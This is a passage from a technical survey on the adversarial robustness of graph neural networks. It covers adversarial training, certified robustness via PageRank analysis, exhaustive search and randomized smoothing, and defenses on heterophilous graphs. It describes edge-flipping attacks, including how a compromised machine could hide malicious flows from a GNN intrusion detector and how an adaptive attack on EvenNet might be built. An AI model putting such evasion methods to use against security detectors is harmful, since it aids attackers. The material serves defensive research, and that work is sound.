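| GCN, self-training | 54.5% | 44.3% |
| GCN, adversarial training | 56.2% | 44.7% |
| Soft Median with diffusion | 61.5% | 55.4% |
| GPRGNN | 50.8% | 46.6% |
| GPRGNN, self-training | 63.7% | 54.9% |
| GPRGNN, adversarial training | 70.1% | 69.0% |

The budget is a percentage of half the combined degree of the test nodes, which is much smaller than the same percentage of all edges. On Cora-ML, 25 percent allows about 200 edge flips for roughly 280 attacked nodes, assuming these nodes have average degree. The percentages are therefore not comparable with those in the 2022 study or the RUNG paper.

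This robustness did not lower GPRGNN's clean accuracy. Without an attack, it reached 73.7 percent on Citeseer, compared with 72.0 percent for the GCN, and both models reached 82.5 percent on Cora-ML. GPRGNN also had higher certified accuracy than the other models.

On Citeseer, the trained GPRGNN beats the GCN by 24.8 points. Self-training accounts for 12.9 of them, adversarial training for only 6.4, and the architecture for 5.5. On Cora-ML, adversarial training accounts for 14.1 points of GPRGNN's 31-point lead. Under PR-BCD on Pubmed, it adds 18 points to the 50.8 percent that GPRGNN reaches with self-training alone. It adds less than two points for the GCN in either column of the table, which supports the claim that the architecture has to be flexible.

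Results for the graph attention network (GAT) also support that claim. In Gosch and colleagues' PR-BCD results at 25 percent, GAT reached 59.8 percent on Citeseer and the GCN 43.8 percent, when both had trained on PR-BCD. GAT also led by 9.5 points on Cora and 6.3 points on Cora-ML. The comparison was mixed under LR-BCD. Gosch and colleagues nevertheless write that an adversarially trained GAT is no more robust than a GCN.

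GPRGNN's results are more credible than those of most earlier defenses. It uses no threshold, random step or matrix decomposition when making predictions that could hide gradients from an attacker. The test attacks ran for at least 400 steps, compared with 20 during training. Soft Median's hard filter apparently stayed in place during the attacks, which would make Soft Median look more robust than it is and GPRGNN's lead look smaller than it is.

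However, the averages come from only three random splits, and the standard errors are often three to five points. A second set of results for LR-BCD on Citeseer gives lower accuracies, 41.7 percent for the GCN and 64.6 percent for GPRGNN, but the gap is similar, and GPRGNN also did better than GRAND. The comparison also lacks an MLP trained on the same pseudo-labels, which would show how much of the remaining accuracy depends on the edges. GPRGNN must still use the edges on Cora-ML, since its accuracy falls from 82.5 to 69.0 percent when the attacker changes them.

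### Dependence on the training attack

An adversarially trained model learns only from the changes its training attack finds. On Citeseer, GPRGNN did best against each attack when it was trained on that attack. Under LR-BCD, its accuracy was 70.1 percent after training on LR-BCD and 68.5 percent after training on PR-BCD. Under PR-BCD, the accuracies were 60.9 and 64.3 percent, respectively. Gosch and colleagues conclude that the permitted changes should suit the application.

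On the other citation graphs, Cora, Cora-ML and Pubmed, GPRGNN was slightly more robust to both attacks at a budget of 25 percent when trained on PR-BCD than on LR-BCD, even though PR-BCD allows the unrealistic changes that LR-BCD was meant to exclude. The differences are about two points under LR-BCD attacks, so they may be due to chance. The argument for limits per node is therefore more that they exclude unrealistic changes than that they improve accuracy.

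The results on the arXiv graph, with about 170,000 papers, are much weaker. Its training nodes all have labels, so self-training plays no part, and the comparison isolates the effect of adversarial training. GPRGNN trained with a budget of 5 percent, and the attacks in this table had a budget of 10 percent:

| Training of GPRGNN | Clean | LR-BCD | PR-BCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 71.9% | 52.3% | 50.3% |
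| On LR-BCD | 70.9% | 53.5% | 48.4% |
| On PR-BCD | 70.3% | 52.7% | 44.4% |

On arXiv, the benefit of training on attacked graphs depends heavily on the attack and the budget. Training on LR-BCD raised accuracy by 1.2 points under that attack but lowered it by 1.9 under PR-BCD. Training on PR-BCD lowered accuracy by 5.9 points under PR-BCD itself. Gosch and colleagues suggest that arXiv's different structure explains why a trainable filter did worse than a fixed one at large budgets. In another arXiv test, with a training budget of 10 percent, an LR-BCD attacker needed twice as many changes as after ordinary training to push GPRGNN's accuracy below an MLP's.

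All of these test attacks closely resemble the training attacks. Gosch and colleagues also tried ordinary PGD on Citeseer, where the trained GPRGNN kept 64.8 percent accuracy at a budget of 25 percent, but PR-BCD is a version of PGD. A gradient-free search, such as the evolutionary attack in *EvA*, would be a more independent check.

### Cost and poisoning

Each weight update requires 20 attack steps on the training graph and another 20 for validation, so adversarial training takes many times as much computation as ordinary training. It is still feasible on large graphs. On the arXiv graph, an epoch took about ten seconds and less than 20 GB of memory, so the maximum of 3,000 epochs would take a little over eight hours. The PGD version that Xu and colleagues used would need several terabytes of memory.

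Poisoning is a more basic problem for adversarial training. The method trains the model to keep its predictions the same on all graphs similar to the one the defender has, and after a poisoning attack that graph already contains the false edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues warn that adversarial training could then reinforce the attack.

Self-training would probably make this worse. In the Pro-GNN experiments, a GCN reached 47.5 percent accuracy on Cora after Metattack had changed 25 percent of the edges. If that GCN supplied the pseudo-labels, more than half of the test nodes would get wrong labels, and the second model would train on them as if they were correct. Gosch and colleagues tested only evasion, so their results don't show whether adversarial training helps against poisoning.

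### Network intrusion detection

The inductive setting suits computer security because new connections appear all the time. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (Galli, Venturi and colleagues, 2025) adapts adversarial training to systems that detect malicious traffic. In its graphs, nodes are network addresses and edges are recorded connections, or flows, with features such as duration and number of bytes. The GNN, E-GraphSAGE, classifies each edge as benign or malicious. Each of 13 threats, from botnets to ransomware, has a separate detector.

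The attacker in this scenario has taken over a machine inside a company's network and wants to hide its malicious flows. The attacker can open extra connections but can't delete other machines' traffic or edit the graph directly. These changes are more limited and realistic than those allowed in most work on citation graphs.

The defense first trains each detector for 100 epochs on ordinary traffic, then for another 100 epochs with growing numbers of altered benign flows added. Each altered flow keeps its features and benign label but gets a new source and destination from among the least connected nodes. Galli and colleagues chose these nodes because they consider them especially vulnerable and attractive to attackers.

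They call this adversarial training, but it has no inner maximization. The rule for rewiring flows does not use the detector, so it produces the same kinds of changes whatever the detector's weaknesses are. The method is closer to data augmentation, like GRAND's random removal of features, and needs far less computation than the loop that Gosch and colleagues use.

Detection improved most for a botnet called Menti. When the compromised machines opened 1 to 20 additional benign connections to random machines, the ordinary detector found an average of 2.7 percent of the malicious flows, and the hardened one found 92.6 percent. Both detectors found all of the malicious flows in unattacked traffic, so these averages must exclude it. The hardened detectors were also clearly better at detecting four other threats under attack. Performance on unattacked traffic stayed about the same. The average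 F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, rose from 0.959 to 0.962 on one dataset and from 0.994 to 0.995 on the other.

None of the attacks adapted to the defense. Galli and colleagues used three preset strategies: extra benign connections to random machines, extra malicious connections to random machines, and new nodes that send benign traffic. The attacker knows that a GNN is in use but doesn't know its configuration and can't see its predictions. Adding benign connections did the most damage, and the defense also trains the GNN on graphs with such connections added. Galli and colleagues note that adversarial training generally works only against predictable attacks similar to its training examples, and can give a false sense of robustness.

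A harder test could keep the same limits on what the attacker can do in the network, but have the attacker train a copy of the hardened detector on similar traffic and search for the connections that best hide the malicious flows. These connections might lead to busy servers instead of random machines. The defense's training doesn't include such connections, because it rewires flows only between poorly connected nodes.

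## Certificates that no edge change can alter a prediction

A certificate proves that no edge change within a given budget can alter a given prediction. This covers attacks that nobody has tried yet, which may still defeat an adversarially trained network. A later attack can break the certificate only if the proof contains a mistake.

The proof applies only within its threat model. A proof that covers two added edges guarantees nothing against an attacker who adds three or who changes a paper's words. A certified prediction can also be wrong, since a network may make the same mistake on every permitted graph. Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of nodes whose predictions are both correct and certified. Most certificates for edge changes cover evasion attacks.

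### Finding the worst graph for a PageRank model

Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, introduced the first certificates for GNNs against edge changes. Their network, a relative of APPNP, averages an MLP's class scores $H$ with personalized PageRank weights. The predicted class $y$ of node $t$ leads another class $c$ by the margin

$$m_{y,c}(t) = \sum_i \pi_{ti}\,\big(H_{iy} - H_{ic}\big),$$

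where $\pi_{ti}$ is the probability that a random walk from $t$ ends at node $i$. Suppose the walk from paper $v$ ends at $v$ or at $a$ with probability 0.4 each and at $b$ with probability 0.2. If the scores of the three papers favor "theory" by 0.5, 0.3 and −0.4, the margin is $0.20 + 0.12 - 0.08 = +0.24$.

An edge attack can't change these scores; it can only redirect the walk toward nodes that favor another class. The prediction is safe if its margin over every other class stays positive on the worst permitted graph.

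If the budget limits only the number of changes at each node, an algorithm called policy iteration finds the worst graph exactly:

1. Start with any permitted set of flips.
2. For every node, compute the average score difference that a walk collects from there on.
3. At each node, choose the flips that lower this value most, up to the node's limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the choices stop changing.

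This works because the method treats edges as directed, so flipping an edge changes only where walks go from one node. In an undirected graph, a flip would change where walks go from both endpoints.

The worst graph is the same for every starting node, so one run for each ordered pair of classes is enough to cover every node, which makes 42 runs for seven classes. Either the worst margin is positive and the prediction is certified, or it is negative and the algorithm has found a successful attack.

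A limit on the total number of changes makes the problem NP-hard, because the attacker has to divide one budget among all nodes. Bojchevski and Günnemann therefore solve a relaxed version that gives the attacker some options no real attacker has. The prediction is certified if the margin is still positive in this version. A negative margin doesn't show that an attack exists, because the relaxed solution may not correspond to a real graph.

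On Cora-ML and Citeseer, Bojchevski and Günnemann could certify far more nodes when the attacker could only remove edges than when it could also add them. Nodes surrounded mostly by nodes of their own class were the most robust. Making the walk stop sooner also helped, and lowered accuracy by at most 0.5 percent. They also used the worst-case margin as a training loss, which raised the share of certified nodes by up to about 13 percent in a test with deletions only.

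However, their budgets allowed no changes to nodes with few outgoing edges. At attack strength $s$, an attacker could change up to $d - 11 + s$ of the edges leaving a node with $d$ outgoing edges, or none if this number was negative. At $s = 6$, the attacker could therefore change only nodes with at least six outgoing edges, while nodes in their version of Cora-ML have 2.8 on average. They also protected a set of edges that keeps the graph connected.

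*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) extends the exact method to attack limits that weight added and deleted edges differently. This suits citation graphs, where adding a false citation to a new paper is much easier than removing a citation from an old one.

### GCNs and exhaustive search

The PageRank method relies on scores that are fixed before averaging starts. In a two-layer GCN, the second layer averages hidden vectors that already depend on the edges, so the output contains products of the attacker's edge choices. Zügner and Günnemann addressed this case for attackers who delete edges in *Certifiable Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks under Structure Perturbations* (2020). They wrote the search for the worst graph as a bilinear program, which contains products of two unknowns, and bounded its solution by repeatedly splitting the problem into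 smaller parts. This certified up to twice as many nodes as a standard linear relaxation. As with the relaxed PageRank method, a node without a certificate may still be robust.

Solver-based tools look for exact answers instead. Earlier ones, such as SCIP-MPNN and GNNev, translate the network and the budget into a mixed-integer program and pass it to a general-purpose solver. Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, replaced the solver with a search of their own, called Roblight. It works as follows:

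1. Mark every edge that the attacker may change as unknown.
2. Compute a lower and an upper bound for every hidden number, whatever the unknown edges turn out to be.
3. Stop if the bounds prove that the predicted class wins, or if a quick test on one permitted graph finds a different prediction.
4. Otherwise, pick an unknown edge near the target, treat "changed" and "unchanged" as separate cases, and return to step 2 for each.

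For a single sum, the bounds are easy to find. If five neighbors contribute 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the attacker can delete two of them, the sum can't fall below 6. Over several layers the bounds become too pessimistic, because they are computed as if the attacker could delete different edges for each hidden number. Each edge settled in step 4 tightens the bounds, but in the worst case the number of cases doubles with each unknown edge.

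Lu and colleagues tested four-layer networks, one layer more than earlier tools could handle reliably. The networks combine neighbors by an ordinary sum, mean or maximum, without a GCN's degree weights. For networks using sums on Cora, the 10,832 test cases covered budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10 edge deletions. Roblight solved 10,826 of them within 300 seconds each, at an average of 0.22 seconds, while GNNev solved 8,122, at an average of 23 seconds.

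Roblight can also compute a node's exact radius, the largest number of deletions that can't change its prediction. On Cora, with a network that sums over neighbors, a single deletion could change the prediction for 580 of the 2,708 papers. Another 349 withstood any one deletion but not every pair. No set of deletions could change the prediction for 1,447 papers, but the average paper in this directed graph has only two incoming edges, so many had few edges to delete. Across five graphs and three ways of combining neighbors, the largest radius among nodes whose predictions could be changed by deletions was 11.

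All of these node tests allowed only deletions. Cora has 5,429 edges to delete but about 7.3 million possible directed edges to add, far too many to settle one by one. Roblight does handle additions when it classifies whole small graphs, such as molecules with about 18 atoms. The exact and relaxed methods compare as follows:

| Method | Networks | Edge changes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
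| Policy iteration, 2019 | PageRank models | Additions and deletions, limits per node | Exact |
| Relaxed program, 2019 | PageRank models | Limits per node and in total, tested on deletions | Certified or open |
| Bilinear program, 2020 | GCN | Deletions | Certified or open |
| Roblight, 2025 | Sum, mean or maximum over neighbors | Tested on up to 10 deletions for nodes | Exact if it finishes in time |

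### Voting over random graphs

Randomized smoothing, a technique from image classification, avoids analyzing the network altogether. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, adapted it to graphs. They take any GNN $f$ and build a smoothed classifier $g$ that runs $f$ on many random versions of the graph and returns the most frequent class:

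$$g(A) = \arg\max_c\; \Pr\big(f(\phi(A)) = c\big).$$

The random function $\phi$ deletes each existing edge with probability $p_-$ and adds each missing edge with probability $p_+$. Earlier methods used one probability for both. On a sparse graph, a single probability either adds far too many edges or deletes hardly any.

Take $p_- = 0.6$ and $p_+ = 0.01$, and suppose that $f$ gives a paper the correct class on 90 percent of the random versions of the clean graph. The attacker then flips one pair of nodes. The noise treats all other pairs the same way on both graphs, so the only relevant difference is how often this edge appears in the random versions:

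| Edge in the random graph | Attacker deletes it: clean, attacked | Attacker adds it: clean, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present | 0.40, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.40 |
| Absent | 0.60, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.60 |

The certificate must hold for every network with a clean vote share of 0.9, so it is calculated for the least favorable one. That network is correct on graphs that are common among versions of the clean graph but rare among versions of the attacked graph.

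If the attacker deletes the edge, the worst network is correct whenever the edge is present. This accounts for 0.4 of its clean vote share and contributes only 0.01 on the attacked graph. The other 0.5 must come from graphs without the edge, which make up 0.6 of the clean versions and 0.99 of the attacked ones. The vote share after the attack is therefore at least

$$0.01 + \frac{0.5}{0.6}\times 0.99 = 0.835.$$

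If the attacker adds the edge, graphs without it come first. They make up 0.99 of the clean versions, enough to contain all the correct answers, but only 0.6 of the attacked ones:

$$\frac{0.9}{0.99}\times 0.6 = 0.545.$$

Both numbers exceed one half, so neither change can alter the smoothed prediction, but the addition leaves almost no margin. The noise deletes an existing edge 60 percent of the time, so the clean vote already includes many graphs without it. The noise adds a given missing edge only 1 percent of the time, so the clean vote contains almost no information about graphs with that edge. Once an attacker adds the edge, 40 percent of the noisy graphs contain it, and the certificate must hold even if the network is wrong on all of them.

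For several flips, the calculation sorts the random graphs by how many of the flipped pairs are linked. With $r$ flips of one kind there are only $r + 1$ groups, however large the graph is. Repeating the calculation for more flips gives the clean vote share that a node needs for a certificate:

| Number of flips | Deletions | Additions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 69.7% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 81.6% | 98.6% |
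| 3 | 88.9% | 99.0% |
| 4 | 93.3% | 99.95% |

In practice, the vote share cannot be computed exactly, so researchers sample random graphs and use a lower confidence bound for the share. The certificate therefore has a small, chosen probability of being wrong. With 100,000 graphs and a 5 percent error probability, even a unanimous vote gives a lower bound of only about 99.997 percent. At this noise level, that bound is high enough to certify a prediction against six edge additions but not seven.

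The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier $g$, not the original network, so anyone who relies on it also has to use the vote for predictions. The certificate depends only on the network's votes, so it works for any GNN, but a low certified accuracy may only mean that the method couldn't prove more predictions robust.

### Certified accuracy on Citeseer

Gosch and colleagues computed these certificates for their adversarially trained networks, with the noise of the example above and 100,000 random graphs. These are the certified accuracies on Citeseer:

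| Model | No change | 1 addition | 3 additions | 4 additions | 5 deletions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | 38.3% | 15.6% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 4.8% |
| APPNP | 47.2% | 41.8% | 32.9% | 26.6% | 36.4% |
| GPRGNN | 56.2% | 50.2% | 44.1% | 37.5% | 46.1% |
| Soft Median with diffusion | 63.5% | 63.0% | 62.0% | 61.5% | 62.3% |
| GPRGNN trained on LR-BCD | 72.3% | 71.1% | 69.1% | 67.9% | 69.8% |
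| GPRGNN trained on PR-BCD | 71.2% | 70.9% | 70.7% | 70.4% | 70.7% |

The required vote shares partly explain the pattern. Seven deletions require a vote share of 98.5 percent, almost the same as two additions, and the certified accuracies for the two budgets are nearly equal. For example, both are 1.9 percent for the GCN and 69.5 percent for GPRGNN trained on LR-BCD.

Even on clean graphs, the GCN's accuracy falls from 72.0 percent without smoothing to 38.3 percent with the vote. Citeseer has 2,110 papers, so adding each missing edge with probability 0.01 gives every paper about 21 random neighbors. Smoothing also deletes edges, which leaves each paper with about 1.4 of its 3.5 genuine neighbors. All papers now have similar degrees, so a GCN layer gives the random neighbors about 90 percent of the weight, the genuine neighbors 6 percent and the paper itself 4 percent. After two layers, every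 paper's vector is close to the average of the whole graph, which makes the classes hard to tell apart.

The other models in the table can keep more of a paper's own information. APPNP gives it a fixed 10 percent of the weight, and the Soft Median version gives it 15 percent. GPRGNN learns this share, and adversarial training tends to increase it.

This also makes the best results less impressive than they look. An MLP's vote would be unanimous, so its certified accuracy would equal its ordinary accuracy at every budget in the table. The certified accuracy of GPRGNN trained on PR-BCD is almost as constant, falling by only 0.8 points from no changes to four added edges. The comparison doesn't include an MLP, so it is unclear how much the edges contribute to the 70 percent.

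Weaker noise would leave more of the graph intact but weaken the guarantee. Bojchevski and colleagues warned that adding edges with probability 0.01 puts about 28 random edges on each node of their Cora-ML graph and destroys its structure. In a test that also covered changes to the features, they added edges with probability 0.00002 and deleted them with probability 0.4. These settings create hardly any random neighbors, but by the calculation above, certifying a prediction against a single added edge then requires a vote share of 99.998 percent.

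They also found additions the hardest changes to certify in their own experiments. APPNP was more robust to edge changes than the GCN and the graph attention network, but they concluded that none of the three was really robust.

Noise that only deletes edges makes it possible to certify predictions against more deletions. This can help even against an attacker who adds edges. If the attacker has added at most five edges, the clean graph is at most five deletions away from the one the defender sees. A certificate for five deletions, computed on the attacked graph, then proves that the smoothed classifier makes the same prediction on both graphs.

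### Certified radii and attack budgets

Four additions anywhere in Citeseer amount to 0.1 percent of its 3,668 edges. A global attack with a budget of 5 percent makes 183 changes, about 46 times as many. Researchers therefore can't use these certificates to confirm or refute the robust accuracies they measure under global attacks.

The gap is smaller for local attacks. The average paper in Citeseer has 3.5 links, so four additions are about 115 percent of its degree, which is more than half of the largest local budget in the 2022 study. For a paper with 20 links, however, four additions are only 20 percent.

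Certifying each node separately understates how many predictions survive an attack with a global budget. Suppose ten papers in a citation graph can each withstand one edge flip but not two, and their neighborhoods don't overlap. With a budget of two flips, separate certificates cover none of the papers, because the attacker could change the prediction for any one of them. But the attacker has to choose one graph for all ten papers, and two flips can change only one prediction. The other nine stay the same, although nobody can say in advance which nine.

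*Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt et al., 2021) turned this idea into a method. The method combines the certificates of single nodes with information about which changes can reach which nodes, then computes the largest number of predictions that a single attack could change. On Citeseer, this raised the average number of certifiable feature changes from 7 to 351. Added edges are harder to certify this way because a new edge can bring a distant part of the graph within reach, while a changed feature in a two-layer GCN reaches only nodes up to two links away. Networks with PageRank weights benefit less from the method, because each prediction already depends on a large part of the graph.

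### Certificates against poisoning

None of these guarantees covers an attacker who changes the graph before training, because that would also change the network $f$. Smoothing can be extended to this case by treating training and prediction together as one function. Each vote then requires training a new network on its own random graph. With the noise used above, a unanimous vote of 1,000 networks would certify a prediction against three added edges, but every network would have to learn from a graph in which most edges are random.

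*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) divides the graph into subgraphs by a fixed rule, without random noise, then trains a separate classifier on each and takes a majority vote. Each edge goes to only one subgraph, so one edge flip can change at most one vote. If 70 of 100 classifiers vote for one class and 30 for another, 19 flips can at worst narrow the vote to 51 against 49, so the prediction is certified for 19 flips. The guarantee holds with certainty and also covers changes to nodes and features.

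However, each classifier receives only a small part of the graph. Dividing Citeseer's edges among 100 subgraphs would leave about 37 in each, so most papers would have no neighbors in a given subgraph and the classifiers would work much like MLPs. Using fewer subgraphs would preserve more of the structure, but each flip would then change a larger share of the votes.

Two certificates that follow the training process assume that the edges stay fixed and deal with other kinds of poisoning. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) covers changes to node features, and *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2025) covers false training labels. Both replace the training of a very wide network with a simpler, nearly equivalent problem, and combine that problem with the attacker's choices in a single mixed-integer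 program. The label certificate is exact, but the feature certificate replaces some quantities with upper and lower bounds, so a prediction that it can't certify may still be robust.

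## When linked nodes do not resemble each other

Most of the tests so far used citation graphs, where papers usually cite papers on the same subject. Many defenses assume this homophily. Jaccard-GCN, GNNGuard and Pro-GNN's smoothness term treat an edge between nodes with different features as a likely attack, and median aggregation discounts any neighbor that differs from the rest. On a heterophilous graph, many genuine edges also link dissimilar nodes.

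### A fraudster and four customers

In a small invented payment network, every account has four links and one feature, "old" or "new". Account $F$ is new and belongs to a fraudster, who has used it to take money from four old accounts that belong to honest customers. Account $V$ is one of these four, and its other three links also go to honest customers' old accounts. Account $H$ and its four neighbors are all old and belong to honest customers.

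| Defense | What it compares | Effect on the edges of $F$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jaccard-GCN | Shared features (none) | Deletes all four |
| GNNGuard | Cosine similarity (0, below the cutoff of 0.1) | Drops all four in the first layer |
| Pro-GNN | Squared distance (0.5, against 0 between two old accounts) | Pushes their weights down in every round |
| Soft Median | Distance from the neighborhood's median | Keeps the customers and discounts $F$'s own vector |

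With the first two defenses, $F$ has no neighbors left, so the network has to classify it by its age alone. That isn't enough if honest people also open new accounts. Pro-GNN might keep some of the weight on $F$'s edges, because its classification loss can penalize lowering that weight when the edges help.

The Soft Median instead fails by discounting $F$'s own features. Four of the five inputs for $F$ are old accounts, so the median is "old" and $F$ is the outlier. At a temperature of 0.2, which Gosch and colleagues used in their comparison, $F$'s own vector keeps less than 0.2 percent of the weight instead of 20 percent. The layer discounts $V$'s edge to $F$ in the same way, so all three accounts look almost identical.

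A plain average does little better. For both $F$ and $V$, it combines one new account with four old ones, so a single averaging layer can't distinguish the fraudster from the victim. A network that stores a node's own features separately from the average of its neighbors can, because it represents $F$ as a new account with only old neighbors and $V$ as an old account with one new neighbor in four.

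### Which edges attackers add

In *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021; not the group behind RGCN) studied how attacks change homophily. Their first theorem is that on a homophilous graph, an edge change increases the attack loss only if it makes the graph more heterophilous, by adding an edge between classes or removing one within a class.

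The theorem covers only a single edge change, made after training, against a two-layer network without a nonlinearity. It assumes that the nodes around the target all have the same degree and the same mix of classes among their neighbors, and that every node's features indicate its class equally clearly. The network must also classify the node at the other end of the changed edge correctly. The converse doesn't hold, since many edges between classes do no harm.

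On heterophilous graphs, the effect depends on the degrees. Take an invented dating network with two groups, scored +1 and −1, in which everyone has four links, all to the other group. Averaging twice, with self-links, gives a person $v$ in the first group a score of +0.36. The attacker adds one link:

| New neighbor of $v$ | Links before the attack | New score of $v$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other group | 1 | +0.34 |
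| Same group | 1 | +0.40 |
| Other group | 4 | +0.40 |
| Same group | 4 | +0.29 |

A neighbor with few links contributes mainly its own features, so the attacker wants a node from the other group. A neighbor with many links mostly passes on the features of its own neighbors, which in this network belong to the group opposite its own, so the attacker wants a node from $v$'s group. The second theorem shows where this switch happens for two classes and a target with $d$ links. If the graph is heterophilous enough, the switch comes when the new neighbor has at least $(d+2)/d$ links, which is 1.5 for $d = 4$. When both nodes have four links, the graph is heterophilous enough if fewer than 25 percent of each node's neighbors share its class.

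Zhu and colleagues then checked the theory with Nettack, allowing one change per target. On Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, every effective change made the graph more heterophilous, and almost all were insertions. They also used FB100, a Facebook network with two classes and a homophily of 0.531, close to what random links would give, and Snap, a patent network with five classes and a homophily of 0.134. Only 50 percent of the effective changes on FB100 and 65 percent on Snap increased heterophily when it was measured with the true classes, but all of them did when it was measured with the classes that a GCN had predicted. Nettack was choosing neighbors that the GCN had assigned to another class, and the GCN's predictions were often wrong. Almost all of these neighbors had only one or two links.

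Even a filter that knew the true class of every node would have kept half of the harmful edges on FB100, because those edges joined nodes of the same class.

### Keeping a node's own features separate

Zhu and colleagues recommend processing a node's own vector separately from its neighbors' vectors, as in the fraud example. An edge attack can't change the features a node starts with, so a separate path gives the network some information that the attacker can't reach. Their third theorem compares a plain average with a layer that gives the node itself a chosen weight $\alpha$:

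$$f(A, X; \alpha) = \big((1-\alpha)\,D^{-1}A + \alpha I\big)\,XW.$$

If $\alpha$ is larger than the node's share in the plain average, the same harmful edge raises the attack loss by strictly less than it does under plain averaging. This holds on homophilous graphs under the conditions of the first theorem.

Several existing networks have this design, including APPNP, GPRGNN and GraphSAGE. GraphSAGE concatenates a node's own vector with the average of its neighbors' vectors instead of mixing the two. The table gives accuracy on the target nodes before and after a poisoning attack with Nettack, which could make at most as many changes as the target had links.

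| Model | Cora | FB100 | Snap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | 82.8 / 18.3 | 56.1 / 0.0 | 30.6 / 2.2 |
| GNNGuard | 77.2 / 58.3 | 67.2 / 0.6 | 28.3 / 9.4 |
| SVD-GCN | 75.6 / 53.3 | 50.6 / 41.7 | 27.8 / 25.0 |
| GPRGNN | 82.2 / 21.7 | 56.7 / 2.8 | 27.8 / 4.4 |
| GraphSAGE | 82.2 / 36.7 | 60.0 / 33.9 | 24.4 / 16.7 |
| APPNP | 72.2 / 58.3 | 58.9 / 36.7 | 28.3 / 25.0 |
| GraphSAGE with low-rank filter | 77.2 / 71.7 | 60.0 / 60.0 | 27.2 / 26.7 |
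| MLP | 64.4 | 57.8 | 30.0 |

GNNGuard did well on Cora but very badly on FB100, where feature similarity is a poor guide to which edges are genuine. A separate path for a node's own features didn't help every network either, since GPRGNN has one but did hardly better than the GCN. GPRGNN learns how much weight to give those features, and ordinary training on a clean graph doesn't adjust that weight to protect against false edges. APPNP's weight is fixed, so training can't remove it.

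GraphSAGE with a low-rank filter has the best results, but it clearly beats the MLP only on Cora. None of the attacks was adaptive, because Zhu and colleagues computed them on a surrogate GCN and gave every model the same altered graphs. The low-rank filter comes from SVD-GCN, which looked good against Nettack until the 2022 study attacked it directly, so the 71.7 percent on Cora may not hold under an attack designed for it.

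Their certificates don't have this weakness, because they cover every attack within the certified radius. On Cora, randomized smoothing certified APPNP's correct predictions against an average of 1.86 added edges or 8.5 deleted edges, compared with 0.06 and 1.8 for the GCN. The smoothed APPNP was 72.0 percent accurate and the MLP 64.6 percent, so APPNP was still using the edges. On FB100 and Snap, however, it was only a little over one point more accurate than the MLP, so the guarantee there covers a model that gains very little from the graph.

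### Similar roles instead of similar features

Zhang and Zitnik recognized that comparing features wouldn't work on heterophilous graphs, so they proposed a variant of GNNGuard that compares nodes' structural roles, meaning the pattern of links around each node. For instance, two accounts with different features can both be hubs. The rest of the method stays the same, so edges between nodes with similar roles get high weights. Zhang and Zitnik describe GNNGuard as the first successful defense of heterophilous graphs.

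This variant still assumes that linked nodes resemble each other in some way. In the payment network, $F$ and its customers all have four links, so comparing degrees would keep the edges between them. If $F$ had cheated 400 customers instead, its role would be very different from theirs, and the defense would again discount the edges that matter most. Roles are also easier to forge than features, because an attacker who can only flip edges can't change a paper's words but changes the degree and surroundings of two nodes with every flip.

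Other groups' results on heterophilous graphs appear to concern the version that compares features. These results include the collapse on FB100 and Ngo and colleagues' finding that GNNGuard deleted every edge in Chameleon. They therefore don't refute the structural variant, but they show that users need to know which kind of graph they have before choosing a version.

### EvenNet and the enemy of my enemy

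Lei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *EvenNet*, looked for a rule that works on both kinds of graph. They started from an old idea about social networks, that the friend of my friend and the enemy of my enemy are both my friends. In a network with two classes where a share $h$ of all edges joins nodes of the same class, a walk of two steps ends in the class where it began with probability

$$h^2 + (1-h)^2.$$

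This probability is 0.82 for both $h = 0.9$ and $h = 0.1$, so nodes two steps away carry the same information on strongly homophilous and strongly heterophilous graphs. At $h = 0.5$ the probability is one half, and they carry no information.

EvenNet is GPRGNN without the odd powers of the normalized adjacency matrix $P$, here without self-links:

$$Z = \sum_{k=0}^{\lfloor K/2 \rfloor} w_k\, P^{2k}\, H,$$

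where $H$ is the output of an MLP for each node and the weights $w_k$ are learned. A node uses its own features and those of nodes two, four or more steps away, but direct neighbors count only if an even path also leads to them.

The idea works less well on heterophilous graphs with more classes. If five classes are equally large and no edge stays within a class, a two-step walk returns to its original class with probability 0.25 and ends in each of the others with probability 0.19, so two neighbors of the same node may well belong to different classes.

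On artificial graphs with two classes, EvenNet stayed accurate when homophily differed between training and testing, as it was designed to. Lei and colleagues trained each model on a graph with a homophily of 0.92 and tested it on another with 0.08. EvenNet's accuracy was 94.6 percent, compared with 95.3 percent when the test graph was also homophilous. GPRGNN's accuracy dropped from 95.9 to 53.5 percent under the same change.

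The improvement was much smaller under Metattack. When it changed 20 percent of the edges, EvenNet had 77.7 percent accuracy on Cora and 71.0 percent on Citeseer, while GPRGNN had 76.3 and 69.6 percent. EvenNet's lead was far larger against DICE, which randomly removes edges within classes and adds edges between them. But DICE pushes the whole graph from homophily to heterophily, which suits EvenNet perfectly, and a real attacker has no reason to do this.

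The attacks on EvenNet used a surrogate GCN or random changes, so they weren't adaptive. Measurements by Lei and colleagues suggest that an adaptive attack could target the relations between nodes two steps apart. Metattack on Cora produced a homophily gap between the training and test parts of the graph of 0.28 for direct neighbors, but only 0.13 for nodes two steps apart. Under the Min-Max attack, the gaps were 0.38 and 0.32, so the two-step relations were hardly more stable than the direct ones. An attacker who knows about EvenNet could choose a target's new neighbor by the classes of that neighbor's own neighbors rather than by its own class, since the false edge brings those nodes within two steps of the target.

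### Squirrel, Chameleon and artificial graphs

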